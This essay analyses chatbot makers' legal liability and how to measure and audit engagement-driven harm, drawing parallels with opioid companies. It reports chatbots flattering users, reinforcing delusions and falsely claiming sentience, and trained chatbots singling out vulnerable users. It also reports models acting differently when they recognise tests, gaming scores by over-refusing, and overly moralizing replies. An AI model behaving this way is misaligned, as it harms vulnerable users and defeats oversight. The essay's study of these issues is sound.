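Chatbot companies can argue that their products consist of words, and that courts have long refused to hold publishers liable for how readers use what they publish. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. If companies could be sued over every harmful sentence, a cautious one might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide at all, which would fail people who have nobody else to talk to.

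But the judges in *Winter* distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. A chatbot can explain a philosopher's view of death, as a book does, or act more like a chart and tell a particular user which pills to combine. The free speech argument is much stronger for the explanation than for the advice, and it is weakest against deception claims because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising.

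The most informative ruling on a chatbot so far is a preliminary one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. She let product liability claims go ahead insofar as they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case or an appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

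Section 230 is a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Meta has a serious argument under it, because users create most of what appears on Instagram and a recommendation is arguably a publisher's choice about what to display. The New Mexico Department of Justice says the court there rejected this defence. The department had argued that it was suing over Meta's own conduct and design. The defence is weaker for chatbots because the company's model writes the reply. OpenAI might still use it where ChatGPT quotes a web page. It could also argue that all the model's text derives from other people's writing, but that argument would protect almost anything a chatbot produced.

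### Causation and prior illness

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. His family alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting them discover his plans. Both accounts could be accurate, and a jury would need the full conversations to judge how ChatGPT's responses affected him.

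A plaintiff's prior illness is a strong defence if the harm would have happened without the chatbot, but a much weaker one if the chatbot made a substantial difference. The law generally does not excuse someone who injures a fragile person just because a healthier person would have survived. Studies of chatbot users cannot show whether the chatbot made the difference for a particular person. Even if sycophancy raised the risk of a crisis by 10%, about ten of every eleven crises among those users would have happened without it. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence from their own case, such as a chat log in which a delusion grows as the chatbot agrees with each step.

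A state suing for deception avoids most of this difficulty, but to prove nuisance it still has to show widespread harm. OpenAI can argue, as Meta did, that young people's mental health has many causes, and can point to users whom ChatGPT has helped.

### Added safeguards

Meta's lawyers told the New Mexico jury that the company continually improved safety and addressed compulsive use without censoring people, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, denied trying to make its products addictive. OpenAI answers the states similarly, saying it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens. It has also built a system to predict users' ages and barred ads aimed at children, according to Fortune (2026).

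These measures count in OpenAI's favour if they work. Florida objects that the parental controls do nothing unless a family links its accounts, and that even then parents receive alerts only in limited situations. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might then avoid making improvements. But if the company denies that a safer design was feasible, the plaintiff can use the improvement to show that it was.

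Safeguards matter most when a court is deciding what a company must do next. Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists the request as undecided. The judge will have to consider ChatGPT as it works now, with the protections OpenAI added in August. Those protections did not exist when Adam Raine used ChatGPT, so OpenAI can rely on them much less in defending against his parents' claims.

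## Internal measurements that would reveal a harmful incentive

OpenAI and its rivals could gather much better evidence about themselves than Florida could, because they hold the conversations, test results and records of who made each decision. Under Premise 6, they should gather this evidence, and the opioid files suggest six quantities to measure.

| Indicator | Quantity | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
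| Concentration | Share of messages or revenue from the heaviest 1% of users | The share is high or rising, and many of these users want to cut down |
| Source of gains | Share of a launch's extra use that comes from people showing signs of distress or dependence | It is several times their share of earlier use |
| Conflicting verdicts | Share of A/B tests in which the more-used version gets worse ratings from experts or, a month later, from users | The company usually releases the more-used version anyway |
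| Overruled objections | Share of staff safety objections that managers overrule, sorted by reason | Managers often cite usage or deadlines, or keep citing weak evidence without gathering more |
| Pay and goals | Share of bonuses and team targets that depends on usage | People who approve releases gain from higher usage, whatever it does to users |
| Dropped fixes | Share of working safety fixes that the company withdraws, sorted by their effect on usage | The company drops fixes that lower usage far more often than the rest |

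These quantities measure an incentive and a company's response to it. A bad result would not prove that any user had come to harm.

### Where the use comes from

Purdue allegedly knew that the top 2% of opioid prescribers wrote most OxyContin prescriptions. A chatbot company can easily calculate what share of messages comes from its heaviest users, but many good products also depend on a few heavy users. Professional programmers, for example, may send half of a coding assistant's messages. A flat subscription can also make revenue look evenly spread when a few subscribers send most of the messages. The company should therefore ask a random sample of its heaviest users whether they want to use the product less. It should be much more concerned if 40% say yes than if 5% do.

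The source of a company's gains reveals more about a harmful incentive than their total. Purdue needed separate sales figures for the doctors it already suspected, because total sales could not have shown how its crush-resistant tablet affected those doctors. A chatbot company can likewise report the results of every A/B test separately for users who show signs of distress or dependence, once it has decided which signs to count.

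Some candidate measurements come from research on chat logs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. A chatbot's false claims about its own sentience predicted over 50% more messages. The study cannot show that romance prolonged the conversations, because an attached user is likely both to declare love and to keep talking. But a correlation is enough for choosing which users to look at.

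### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company runs an A/B test, and the new version raises daily use by 2%. The table shows the results per 1,000 users.

| | Signs of distress or dependence | Everyone else | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Messages per person per day, old version | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Messages per person per day, new version | 66 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
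| Increase | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Extra messages per day | 120 | 98 | 218 |
| Share of the gain | 55% | 45% | 100% |

The 20 at-risk users make up 2% of all users and account for 55% of the gain. Heavy users account for a large part of almost any gain, so the company should compare that figure with the at-risk group's share of earlier use. The group sent 1,200 of the original 11,000 messages, or 11%. If everyone's use had risen by the same percentage, the group would have accounted for 11% of the gain, a fifth of its actual share.

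An average across all users can hide the harm as well as the source of the gain. Suppose the company asks users whether the chatbot kept them up later than they wanted. In the at-risk group, 20% say yes with the old version and 26% with the new one. Among everyone else, 5% say yes with either version. The overall share rises from 5.3% to 5.4%, a change that a manager would probably ignore.

The split alone would not justify blocking the release, because six more messages a day might mean that a distressed man is getting useful help. The answers about sleep make that less likely, which is the reason to measure outcomes as well as message counts.

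### Errors in the split

Message counts vary widely between people, so estimates for a small group are imprecise. Suppose the standard deviation is 120 messages a day in the at-risk group and 20 among everyone else. A test with 50,000 users on each version would include only 1,000 at-risk users per version. The 95% confidence interval for the change in their average use would run from a fall of 4.5 messages a day to a rise of 16.5, so the company could not tell whether their use had gone up.

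With a million users on each version, the interval would narrow to between 3.6 and 8.4 extra messages, and the group's share of the gain would lie between roughly 38% and 72%. Real risk groups may be much smaller than 2%. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed heightened attachment to ChatGPT, or 1,500 in a million. A smaller company would have to combine several tests or run them longer. It should also choose the groups in advance, because splitting a test by twenty kinds of user will probably produce an alarming result by chance.

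A company testing a warmer version of its product should use what users wrote before the test began to identify those at risk, since the warmer version may encourage people to confide more and so change who counts as at risk. New users have no earlier conversations, so they need a separate category.

An automated classifier can also look accurate and still fail at this task. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark about chatbots' long-term memory, reports a check of its sycophancy judge against human labels on 50 samples. The judge caught 81% of the bad replies, and 83% of the replies it flagged were bad. But most of the sampled replies were bad, and the published rates imply that the judge wrongly flagged 5 of the 19 acceptable ones.

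Recognising a distressed person is a different task from recognising a flattering reply, but the same error rates illustrate the difficulty. In the example, a detector with those rates would flag 16 of the 20 people at risk and about 258 of the other 980. The average increase among flagged users would then be less than half a message a day instead of six. A company can correct for this if it knows how often the detector wrongly flags ordinary users, which it can learn only by having people check a large random sample.

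### When the more popular version is worse

Practice Fusion kept its alert running after it reported both a shift toward extended-release opioids and poor results for patients taking them. An AI company could count how often its own results show a similar conflict, with higher engagement but worse outcomes for users, and record which version it then releases.

OpenAI wrote that its A/B tests before the April 2025 update lacked "the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail. It would help to have experts rate replies without knowing which version produced them or which one users preferred. It would also help to ask a random sample of users, including people who had since left, whether the advice had turned out well a month later. Even a month may be too short, because someone flattered into opening a café may still be happy with the advice.

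Automated raters can also score courtesy as flattery. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took Reddit comments telling people that they had behaved badly and had a model rewrite them to acknowledge the recipient's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet common automated measures of "social sycophancy" scored the rewritten comments as much more sycophantic. In an experiment with 200 people, participants rated such rewrites 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale than the original human comments, and thought the recipient would be more likely to listen. Rewriting replies that models had originally written raised ratings by only 0.13 points. A company that treated all warmth as a defect would make its chatbot worse at delivering bad news.

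### Records of decisions

The other three indicators come from a company's paperwork. Purdue and OpenAI overruled warnings from their own staff. For each objection, a company could record who raised it, what evidence they had, who overruled it and why. "Too subjective" is a fair reason to overrule an objection once, but a company that gives this reason ten times without building a better test is choosing not to find out whether the objections are right.

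The rate of overruled objections can be misleading. It can be high simply because a company encourages staff to raise every small worry, and it will fall to zero if people give up objecting. The rate also depends on how a company labels objections, as with Mallinckrodt's "peculiar" orders. An AI company could likewise file objections as "feedback", so the count should include what staff write in chat channels as well as formal reports.

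Mallinckrodt paid a bonus for each opioid prescription above target. The equivalent measurement at an AI company is the share of a product manager's bonus that depends on daily users, return rate or revenue. A figure of zero would be only mildly reassuring, because employees who own stock gain from growth anyway, and salaried staff at Purdue kept the sales visits going. Team goals therefore matter too, such as the 5% rise in daily users that OpenAI reportedly sought in late 2025. A usage goal is less worrying if a bad result on users' welfare can cancel the reward.

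One indicator is whether a company drops safety fixes more often when they lower usage. It comes from the Purdue memo that treated a suspect doctor's falling prescriptions as a reason to resume visits. Suppose a company tests 30 safety fixes that are about equally good at preventing harmful replies. It keeps 18 of the 20 that leave usage unchanged (90%) but only 3 of the 10 that lower it (30%). That gap would be strong evidence that the company was choosing fixes based on their effect on usage.

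But a fix can also lower usage because it makes the product worse. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy had fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6, while "wet blanket" replies (overly discouraging or moralizing ones) had become slightly more common. A manager may be right to withdraw a fix that makes the chatbot preachy. Splitting the fall in usage by risk group would help identify such cases, because a preachy chatbot should put off nearly everyone, including low-risk users.

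### Tests of flattery and engagement-seeking

Outside researchers can't see most of these records, but they can test how models reply. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far a model's stated support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent belief. For each of 349 claims, they generated 32 messages ranging from sceptical to convinced, and screened out any that offered new evidence. Two other models then estimated the probability that each message and each reply implied. For each claim, the researchers fitted this equation:

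logit(*c*) = α + β × logit(*v*) + ε

Here *v* is the probability implied by the user's message and *c* is the probability implied by the reply. The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives more weight to changes near certainty. α is the model's starting position on the claim, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100, so a score of zero means the user's belief makes no difference. The table gives scores from August 2026.

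| Model | User discusses the claim | User sets a task that assumes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

Suppose a model's reply to a neutral user implies that a claim is 50% likely. With a score of 28, its reply to someone who seems 90% sure would imply about 65%, and with a score of 70, 82%. The second column covers only tasks where the truth matters, such as a doctor asking for a report that justifies discharging a patient. All 18 models in the study deferred more on tasks than in discussion. Changing which model did the judging barely affected the ranking but changed the task scores by 6 to 34 points.

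A chatbot with a low score can still hold a user's attention in other ways. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) counts any output that steers people toward prolonged or repeated use as a chatbot "dark pattern". *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this directly, using 969 opening messages, some from real ChatGPT conversations and some rewritten from them. It checks the replies for nine faults, including engagement hooks, flattery, deference, claims to have feelings and offering the chatbot as a replacement for human relationships.

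| Model | Checks failed, opening message | Checks failed, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |

Claude-Opus-5.5 failed 28.6% of the checks on opening messages. Grok-3 failed 67.3%, the most of the 26 models. The researchers chose messages that at least one older model had already failed on, so these rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Some of the standards are also debatable. A model fails a check if it says "we" in a way that implies it is human, which seems much less serious than telling a lonely user to rely on it alone.

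Anthropic's model did best on the Pander Score and xAI's did best on EUDAIMONIA. The studies tested different model versions and measured different things. A company could truthfully advertise whichever result suited it.

Even for a single kind of sycophancy, models can rank differently depending on how the user pushes back. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven models judge short moral stories, then replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback from the user. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often with the line than without it when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was affected more by the mild questioning, with increases of 13.1 points for the opposite opinion and 21.7 for the questioning.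 Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated.

Huang and Zhang also found an average that hid a vulnerable group, in this case a group of questions. A stated opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts by 25.5 points overall, but by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its verdict had been close to evenly split. People often ask for advice about such unclear cases. On arithmetic problems, one model changed its answers because it had redone the sum and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without any working. A count of changed answers does not distinguish corrections from abandoned right answers.

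Another audit, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), cites research showing that sycophancy scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also notes the concern that researchers often use automated judges without checking whether people see the same sycophancy.

### What companies publish

System cards mostly report tests of this kind, which measure how a model replies. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* covers tests on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. The company's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on a set of safety tests that includes user wellbeing, though Anthropic notes that, on its own website, safety instructions improved how the model handled harm. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of its tests for users under 18, including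 emotional reliance.

OpenAI's results are hard to follow over time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gave the August 2025 version of GPT-5 a score of 50.7% on emotional reliance and the October version 97.6%. The GPT-5.1 card later gave what appears to be the same August version 68.8%. This discrepancy is not necessarily improper. OpenAI explains in *GPT-5.6 August Updates* that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare scores from different cards. But OpenAI could keep one private test unchanged and run it on every release to see whether the models were improving.

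The blogger thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's measures for mental health, reliance and self-harm track only whether the model broke its policy. A chatbot could pass every such test and still get most of its growth from people who wish they could stop using it. Kirgis and colleagues note that, apart from a few public reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, little is known about how chatbots affect their users' beliefs and mental health at scale.

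### The privacy objection

A company can't find out which users are distressed unless a person or a program reads what they write. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. One member, Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. People who know that a company is looking for signs of despair may stop confiding in its chatbot, including some who have nobody else to tell.

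The objection is strong against some of the six indicators but irrelevant to others. The records of objections, pay and dropped fixes contain little or nothing about users. Measuring concentration requires only message counts. Follow-up surveys require consent, but nobody has to read the conversations. The objection is strongest against measuring the source of gains, which requires a sensitive label for each person in a test.

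A company could reduce the intrusion by having software assign the labels, deleting them when the test ends and keeping only totals for large groups. Staff would still have to read some conversations to check the software, but these could come from volunteers. The real messages in EUDAIMONIA came from people who had agreed to anonymous collection in return for free use of ChatGPT. But volunteers may differ from other users, and the most troubled people may be the least willing to take part.

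The worst outcome would be for the company to use a list of vulnerable people to sell them things or keep them talking. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, chatbots trained on approval learned to single out vulnerable users, and labels identifying these users would make that easier. The labels should therefore never reach the teams that train models or sell advertising. A company that cannot guarantee this should rely on surveys and accept a less precise answer.

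### The gaming objection

A measure often becomes unreliable once people have a reason to improve the score. Botas and colleagues point out that a model could get a good Pander Score by holding rigid beliefs and ignoring new evidence, or do better on tasks by refusing more of them. A company could also lower its count of at-risk users by making its classifier less sensitive.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that they treat a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that the company found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, and complains that it gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model's reasoning may also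 be unreliable evidence. When Williams's team let their trained chatbots reason in a hidden scratchpad, the reasoning was mostly distorted to justify whatever the training had rewarded.

Hidden test questions help against developers training a model to pass the public ones. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but withheld 229 longer conversations. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra, released that September, had the lowest failure rates on both sets, so their developers had not simply trained them on the public questions.

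Live A/B tests are harder for a model to game because it is answering real users. The company can still game them by changing definitions, so it should fix the risk groups and survey questions before it sees any results, and keep calculating the old version of a measure for a while after adopting a new one. Pairing measures that simple tricks push in opposite directions also helps. For example, a model that disagrees with everybody will score well on sycophancy but badly on "wet blanket" replies. Bonuses are a harder problem, because managers who earn more when the at-risk group's share of a gain falls will want a narrower definition of "at risk". The people who set that definition should therefore not share in the bonus.

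## What outside audits can and cannot find

A company that defines its own risk groups, runs its own tests and grades its own results can make mistakes that nobody notices. An outside audit can catch them, but how much it helps depends on who appoints the auditor, what the auditor may see, what counts as failure, and who reads the report. An auditor with access to every file can still miss a problem that the audit contract doesn't mention, and a damning report may change nothing if only the company reads it.

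Opioid makers faced several kinds of outside checks in the years when their own files showed problems. Those checks are useful evidence for premise 6 because AI companies may soon face similar ones.

### Purdue's independent reviewer

When Purdue settled its first criminal case in 2007, it also signed a five-year monitoring contract, the *Corporate Integrity Agreement*, with the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. The agreement required Purdue to hire an outside firm as its reviewer. Purdue chose the firm, but the inspector general could reject the choice or later remove a firm that lacked independence. The reviewer's reports went to Purdue and the inspector general. Purdue could mark parts of its submissions as trade secrets, which might exempt them from release under freedom of information law.

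In the second and fourth years, the reviewer examined Purdue's policies and systems. Every year it also checked a sample of 125 records.

| Records | Number | What the reviewer checked |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' questions that made Purdue's compliance officer suspect a sales representative | 40 | Why the officer was suspicious, and what Purdue did |
| Questions on the same sensitive subjects that raised no suspicion | 20 | Whether Purdue had followed its policy in clearing them |
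| Other questions that arose from sales contacts | 15 | Whether staff had put them in the right category |
| Managers' notes on representatives who had faced a compliance review | 40 | Why the review began, and what Purdue did |
| Managers' notes on other representatives | 10 | Whether any note of an improper statement had led to a review |

The sensitive subjects included addiction, tolerance and abuse. If a representative hinted that OxyContin was hardly addictive, the doctor might ask Purdue's medical staff about it, which would leave a record. This was a clever way to detect the 2007 offence of lying to doctors. Purdue's sales managers also had to spend at least five days a year watching each representative at work. But the reviewer saw only the managers' notes, and the agreement did not require the reviewer to attend visits or interview doctors. If a manager ignored a false claim, it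 would not appear in the notes.

The audit's scope left a larger gap. The agreement covered FDA and federal health program rules, but the duty to prevent diversion comes from drug control law, which the DEA enforces. The nine subjects it assigned to the reviewer did not include the program in which Purdue's staff decided whether to keep visiting suspicious doctors. The reviewer therefore checked what representatives told doctors, but not which doctors they visited.

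### How Purdue could comply and still pay for volume

The inspector general closed the agreement with Purdue in January 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the civil counterpart to Purdue's 2020 guilty plea. Purdue admitted in that plea to conspiring to defraud the DEA, and the conspiracy was under way the entire time the inspector general's agreement was in force.

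Purdue also admitted to a crime closer to the reviewer's work. The agreement required policies to keep speaking fees lawful, and the reviewer had to examine how Purdue funded promotional events. Yet Purdue admitted in its U.S. Department of Justice plea that it began conspiring to pay two doctors for prescriptions in about June 2009, and the conspiracy lasted until about March 2017, whatever the reviewer reported.

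The agreement required Purdue to adopt policies ensuring that financial incentives did not "inappropriately motivate" improper promotion, and it required the reviewer to describe how much pay depended on a product's performance. But the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that from 2010 to 2013, Purdue tied its representatives' incentive pay to the volume of OxyContin prescribed by the doctors they visited. Representatives who missed their sales goals could face improvement plans. Purdue denies the settlement's allegations except those it admitted in its plea.

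Purdue's agreement neither banned nor capped pay based on volume, so a reviewer could complete the task by reporting that bonuses rose with prescriptions. The reviewer could also have called the bonuses a weakness and recommended a change, and Purdue would have had to respond. But a compliance audit compares a company's conduct with a set of rules, so a company can pass with a volume incentive intact if the rules permit it.

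The allegations also suggest what a better-targeted audit would have found. In April 2011 Purdue listed 134 prescribers whose prescriptions had dropped sharply after it introduced the crush-resistant tablet, a possible sign that their patients had been abusing the old one. Purdue was still visiting about a third of them. An auditor could have found this without reading any emails, by comparing a list of sales visits with a list of falling prescriptions. In 2012 Purdue's employees asked to resume visits to more than 180 of the Region Zero prescribers, whom the company had told them to avoid. The staff who reviewed such requests could see how many sales each prescriber generated.

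The penalties were either small or enormous. Purdue would have owed $2,500 for each day it failed to hire a reviewer or run a required program. In June 2011 the company cut its OxyContin sales forecast to $2.8 billion, or about $7.7 million a day. The inspector general's stronger penalty was exclusion from federal health programs, which supplied over 30% of OxyContin revenue, according to a 2012 budget presentation. An agency may hesitate to use a penalty that could destroy a company and disrupt patients' treatment.

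Purdue did not admit in 2020 to new lies about how often OxyContin causes addiction, and the monitoring under the agreement may be one reason. But the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Purdue trained representatives to answer worries about addiction by talking about "dependence" and "tolerance" instead. A reviewer looking for plainly false statements could easily have missed this tactic.

### Suspicious orders and the missing denominator

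Opioid companies had a duty to report suspicious orders, which left them to audit their own customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's charges against Purdue refer to "effective controls" against diversion, but each company designed its own monitoring system and decided which alerts to forward to the DEA.

The U.S. Department of Justice settlement describes how Purdue's order monitoring committee handled a Florida pharmacy in about 2010. A district manager had reported that the pharmacy's car park was full of cars from other states, including Kentucky. The pharmacy was mainly filling prescriptions for 80-milligram OxyContin tablets from doctors whom staff had already reported to Purdue's diversion program. Its owner said he would not question what a doctor prescribed. The committee, which shared many members with the diversion program, allegedly voted to "continue to monitor" the pharmacy,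 and Purdue let its representatives keep visiting until 2015.

A regulator who received no report about this pharmacy would have had no reason to ask about it. The regulator needed the full list of alerts, including those the company had dismissed. Mallinckrodt reported 33 orders, a number that looks damning only when compared with the thousands its system had flagged. An AI company could likewise publish the number of dangerous conversations its staff escalated, but an auditor would learn little from that number without knowing how many the company's software had flagged.

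### The FDA's risk program

Nobody could tell whether the FDA's program for reducing the risks of opioids was working. From 2012 the agency required makers of extended-release opioids to fund training in safe prescribing, but doctors did not have to take it. The program aimed to train 80,000 prescribers by early 2015, and fewer than half that number had completed a course by then. The companies assessed the program themselves and sent their reports to the FDA.

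Heyward, Moore and colleagues obtained these reports and the FDA's reviews through a freedom of information request. They found in *Evaluation of the Extended-Release/Long-Acting Opioid Prescribing Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (2020) that after five years neither the FDA nor the companies could say whether the program had reduced inappropriate prescribing or improved patients' health. Much of the evidence came from surveys of doctors who may not have been typical. In *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), HHS inspectors also judged that the effectiveness of the FDA's opioid programs was uncertain.

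Better evidence was available, since drug companies could buy prescription data on named doctors. If the FDA had introduced the training in randomly chosen regions first, it could have compared prescribing there with prescribing elsewhere. Chatbot companies could easily repeat the mistake. A company might truthfully report that 95% of heavy users saw a reminder to take a break, but it would be more useful to know whether those users slept more than similar users who saw no reminder.

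### The auditor in the Meta settlement

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states gives its auditor a much stronger position than Purdue's reviewer had. Meta and a committee of state attorneys general choose the auditor together, and Meta pays the auditor's reasonable costs. PPC Land (2026) reports a late October deadline for the choice. The auditor can interview staff and examine raw data, internal documents and internal communications that are reasonably relevant to the settlement's terms. Meta may withhold legally privileged material but has to describe what it withheld. If the two sides can't agree on a work plan, the auditor sets one.

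The settlement also defines some failures in numbers. Within a year, for example, the age checks Meta licenses from other companies may mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, and no more than 3% of those aged 13 to 15. An auditor can test these limits without deciding what "reasonable" means.

Some of Meta's duties under the settlement concern process. Meta must interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, and give the auditor separate data on how the pauses work for teenagers who average at least that much. Separating the heavy users is sensible, but even if the pauses have no effect, Meta can still be presumed to have complied if it documents an assessment, considers changes and explains why it made none. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement lacks "effectiveness obligations" and that someone independent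 must measure the harm young people experience.

Most of the auditor's recommendations are non-binding. But if the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it and get the auditor's approval within 90 days. The auditor can also take concerns directly to the states' committee, which represents the offices of at most six attorneys general. Purdue's reviewer had no comparable power to approve a remedy, though the inspector general could punish Purdue for breaching its agreement.

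Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, objects that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents won't be able to use the data to judge Instagram's safety for themselves. He is probably right that parents won't see the data, but PPC Land reports that the auditor must publish a summary of each final report, including its recommendations and whether Meta adopted them. The first summary is unlikely to appear before late 2027. Outside researchers could learn from a summary that Meta ignored a recommendation, but they would need the underlying figures to check whether the recommendation was good.

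Even with full access, the audit would cover whether Meta carries out the settlement's product changes, not how Meta chooses other changes to its feed. Meta could keep every promise about teenagers' bedtimes and still select new features based on time spent. The settlement also forbids Meta from making misleading claims about its teen safety features, but it expressly excludes that term from the audit.

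Under the settlement, Meta's limits tighten only if its rivals accept similar ones, and the definition of a new rival excludes products whose main function is an AI chatbot. The exclusion makes some sense for a homework assistant, which is not much like Instagram, but it also covers companion apps. A teenager who reaches Instagram's two-hour limit can spend the rest of the evening talking to a companion character, and that app will not count as a new rival however many teenagers do this.

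### Testing ChatGPT without the company's help

Researchers can test a publicly available chatbot without anyone's permission. They choose the questions, decide what counts as failure and publish what they find, so they do well on three of the four features but are weak on access.

The "spirals of delusion" study by Kirgis and colleagues showed how much it matters whether an audit tests the product people use. It compared ChatGPT with its API, an interface that lets programmers send messages to the model automatically. Most researchers test through the API because it is faster and cheaper. According to OpenAI's documentation, the two API models in the study matched those in ChatGPT.

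The researchers began with 14 opening messages about conspiracies, pseudoscience or experiences resembling psychosis and mania. An AI model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 exchanges. The researchers ran each scenario on GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both ChatGPT and the API, making 56 conversations. For the ChatGPT half, human assistants copied every message by hand. Two people graded each reply for four bad behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four good ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

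GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in ChatGPT, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, behaving worse in ChatGPT. An API test would therefore have overstated GPT-4o's bad behaviour in the product people used and understated GPT-5's, so an auditor cannot correct API scores by a fixed amount. Possible reasons for the differences include extra instructions and filters in ChatGPT, and a system that passes sensitive conversations to a different model, but outsiders cannot see which of these applied.

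The researchers also compared their API results from early October 2025 with earlier ones from mid-August, using the same 14 openings. GPT-5's bad behaviours outnumbered its good ones by about ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o changed little. GPT-5 graded the replies in this comparison, which calls for some caution, though the researchers' other main results did not depend on whether people or GPT-5 did the grading.

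The reversal was an improvement, and it may reflect the changes OpenAI made to GPT-5 that October to handle distress better. A safety test still shows how a model behaved on the day of the test, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such rapid changes make testing practically useless. But an API audit from August would have given the model a poor result that was out of date by October, and a good result could become outdated just as quickly.

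Outside tests are most useful for checking a company's public claims. OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and the study supports this. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, although GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply. Because the study tested conversations rather than single replies, it could also show that GPT-4o suggested outside help most often near the start and less as the conversation went on, while GPT-5 suggested it increasingly often, which is better for a user who is getting worse.

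The study was small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately. It left out ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and 20 exchanges are few compared with the thousands in some real cases. In one conversation, the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then in hospital while still typing, and GPT-5 went along with it. A larger limit is that conversations of any length cannot show why OpenAI released one model rather than another.

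### Audit duties in Europe and the American states

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company hires and pays the auditor, subject to rules on independence, and must give it access to relevant data and premises. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company has met its duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to users' mental well-being. The company must publish the report, though it may remove confidential information.

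These duties apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI would be large enough, since it reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. The audit could be valuable if the auditor tested the company's risk assessment against its experiments. An audit that checked only whether an assessment existed would have the same weakness as Purdue's agreement.

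The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. Under enforcement powers that began in August 2026, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company can't pick a friendly auditor for these evaluations. But the Commission has many risks to examine, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and may have little time to study how often users return.

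California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires safeguards against conversations that encourage suicide. From July 2027, it will also require yearly reports to the state. An earlier version of the bill required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, jointly proposed a California measure that included independent child-safety audits, with reports to the attorney general. Such audits would be an improvement on company promises. However, an auditor could confirm that a chatbot shows a crisis line to a suicidal teenager without asking how the company chose the model that continues the conversation.

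### Access for testing an engagement incentive

An auditor testing for an engagement incentive has to connect what the company measured, what it decided, and what happened to users. The previous section lists the indicators to calculate. The table shows what could go wrong if the auditor lacks part of the evidence.

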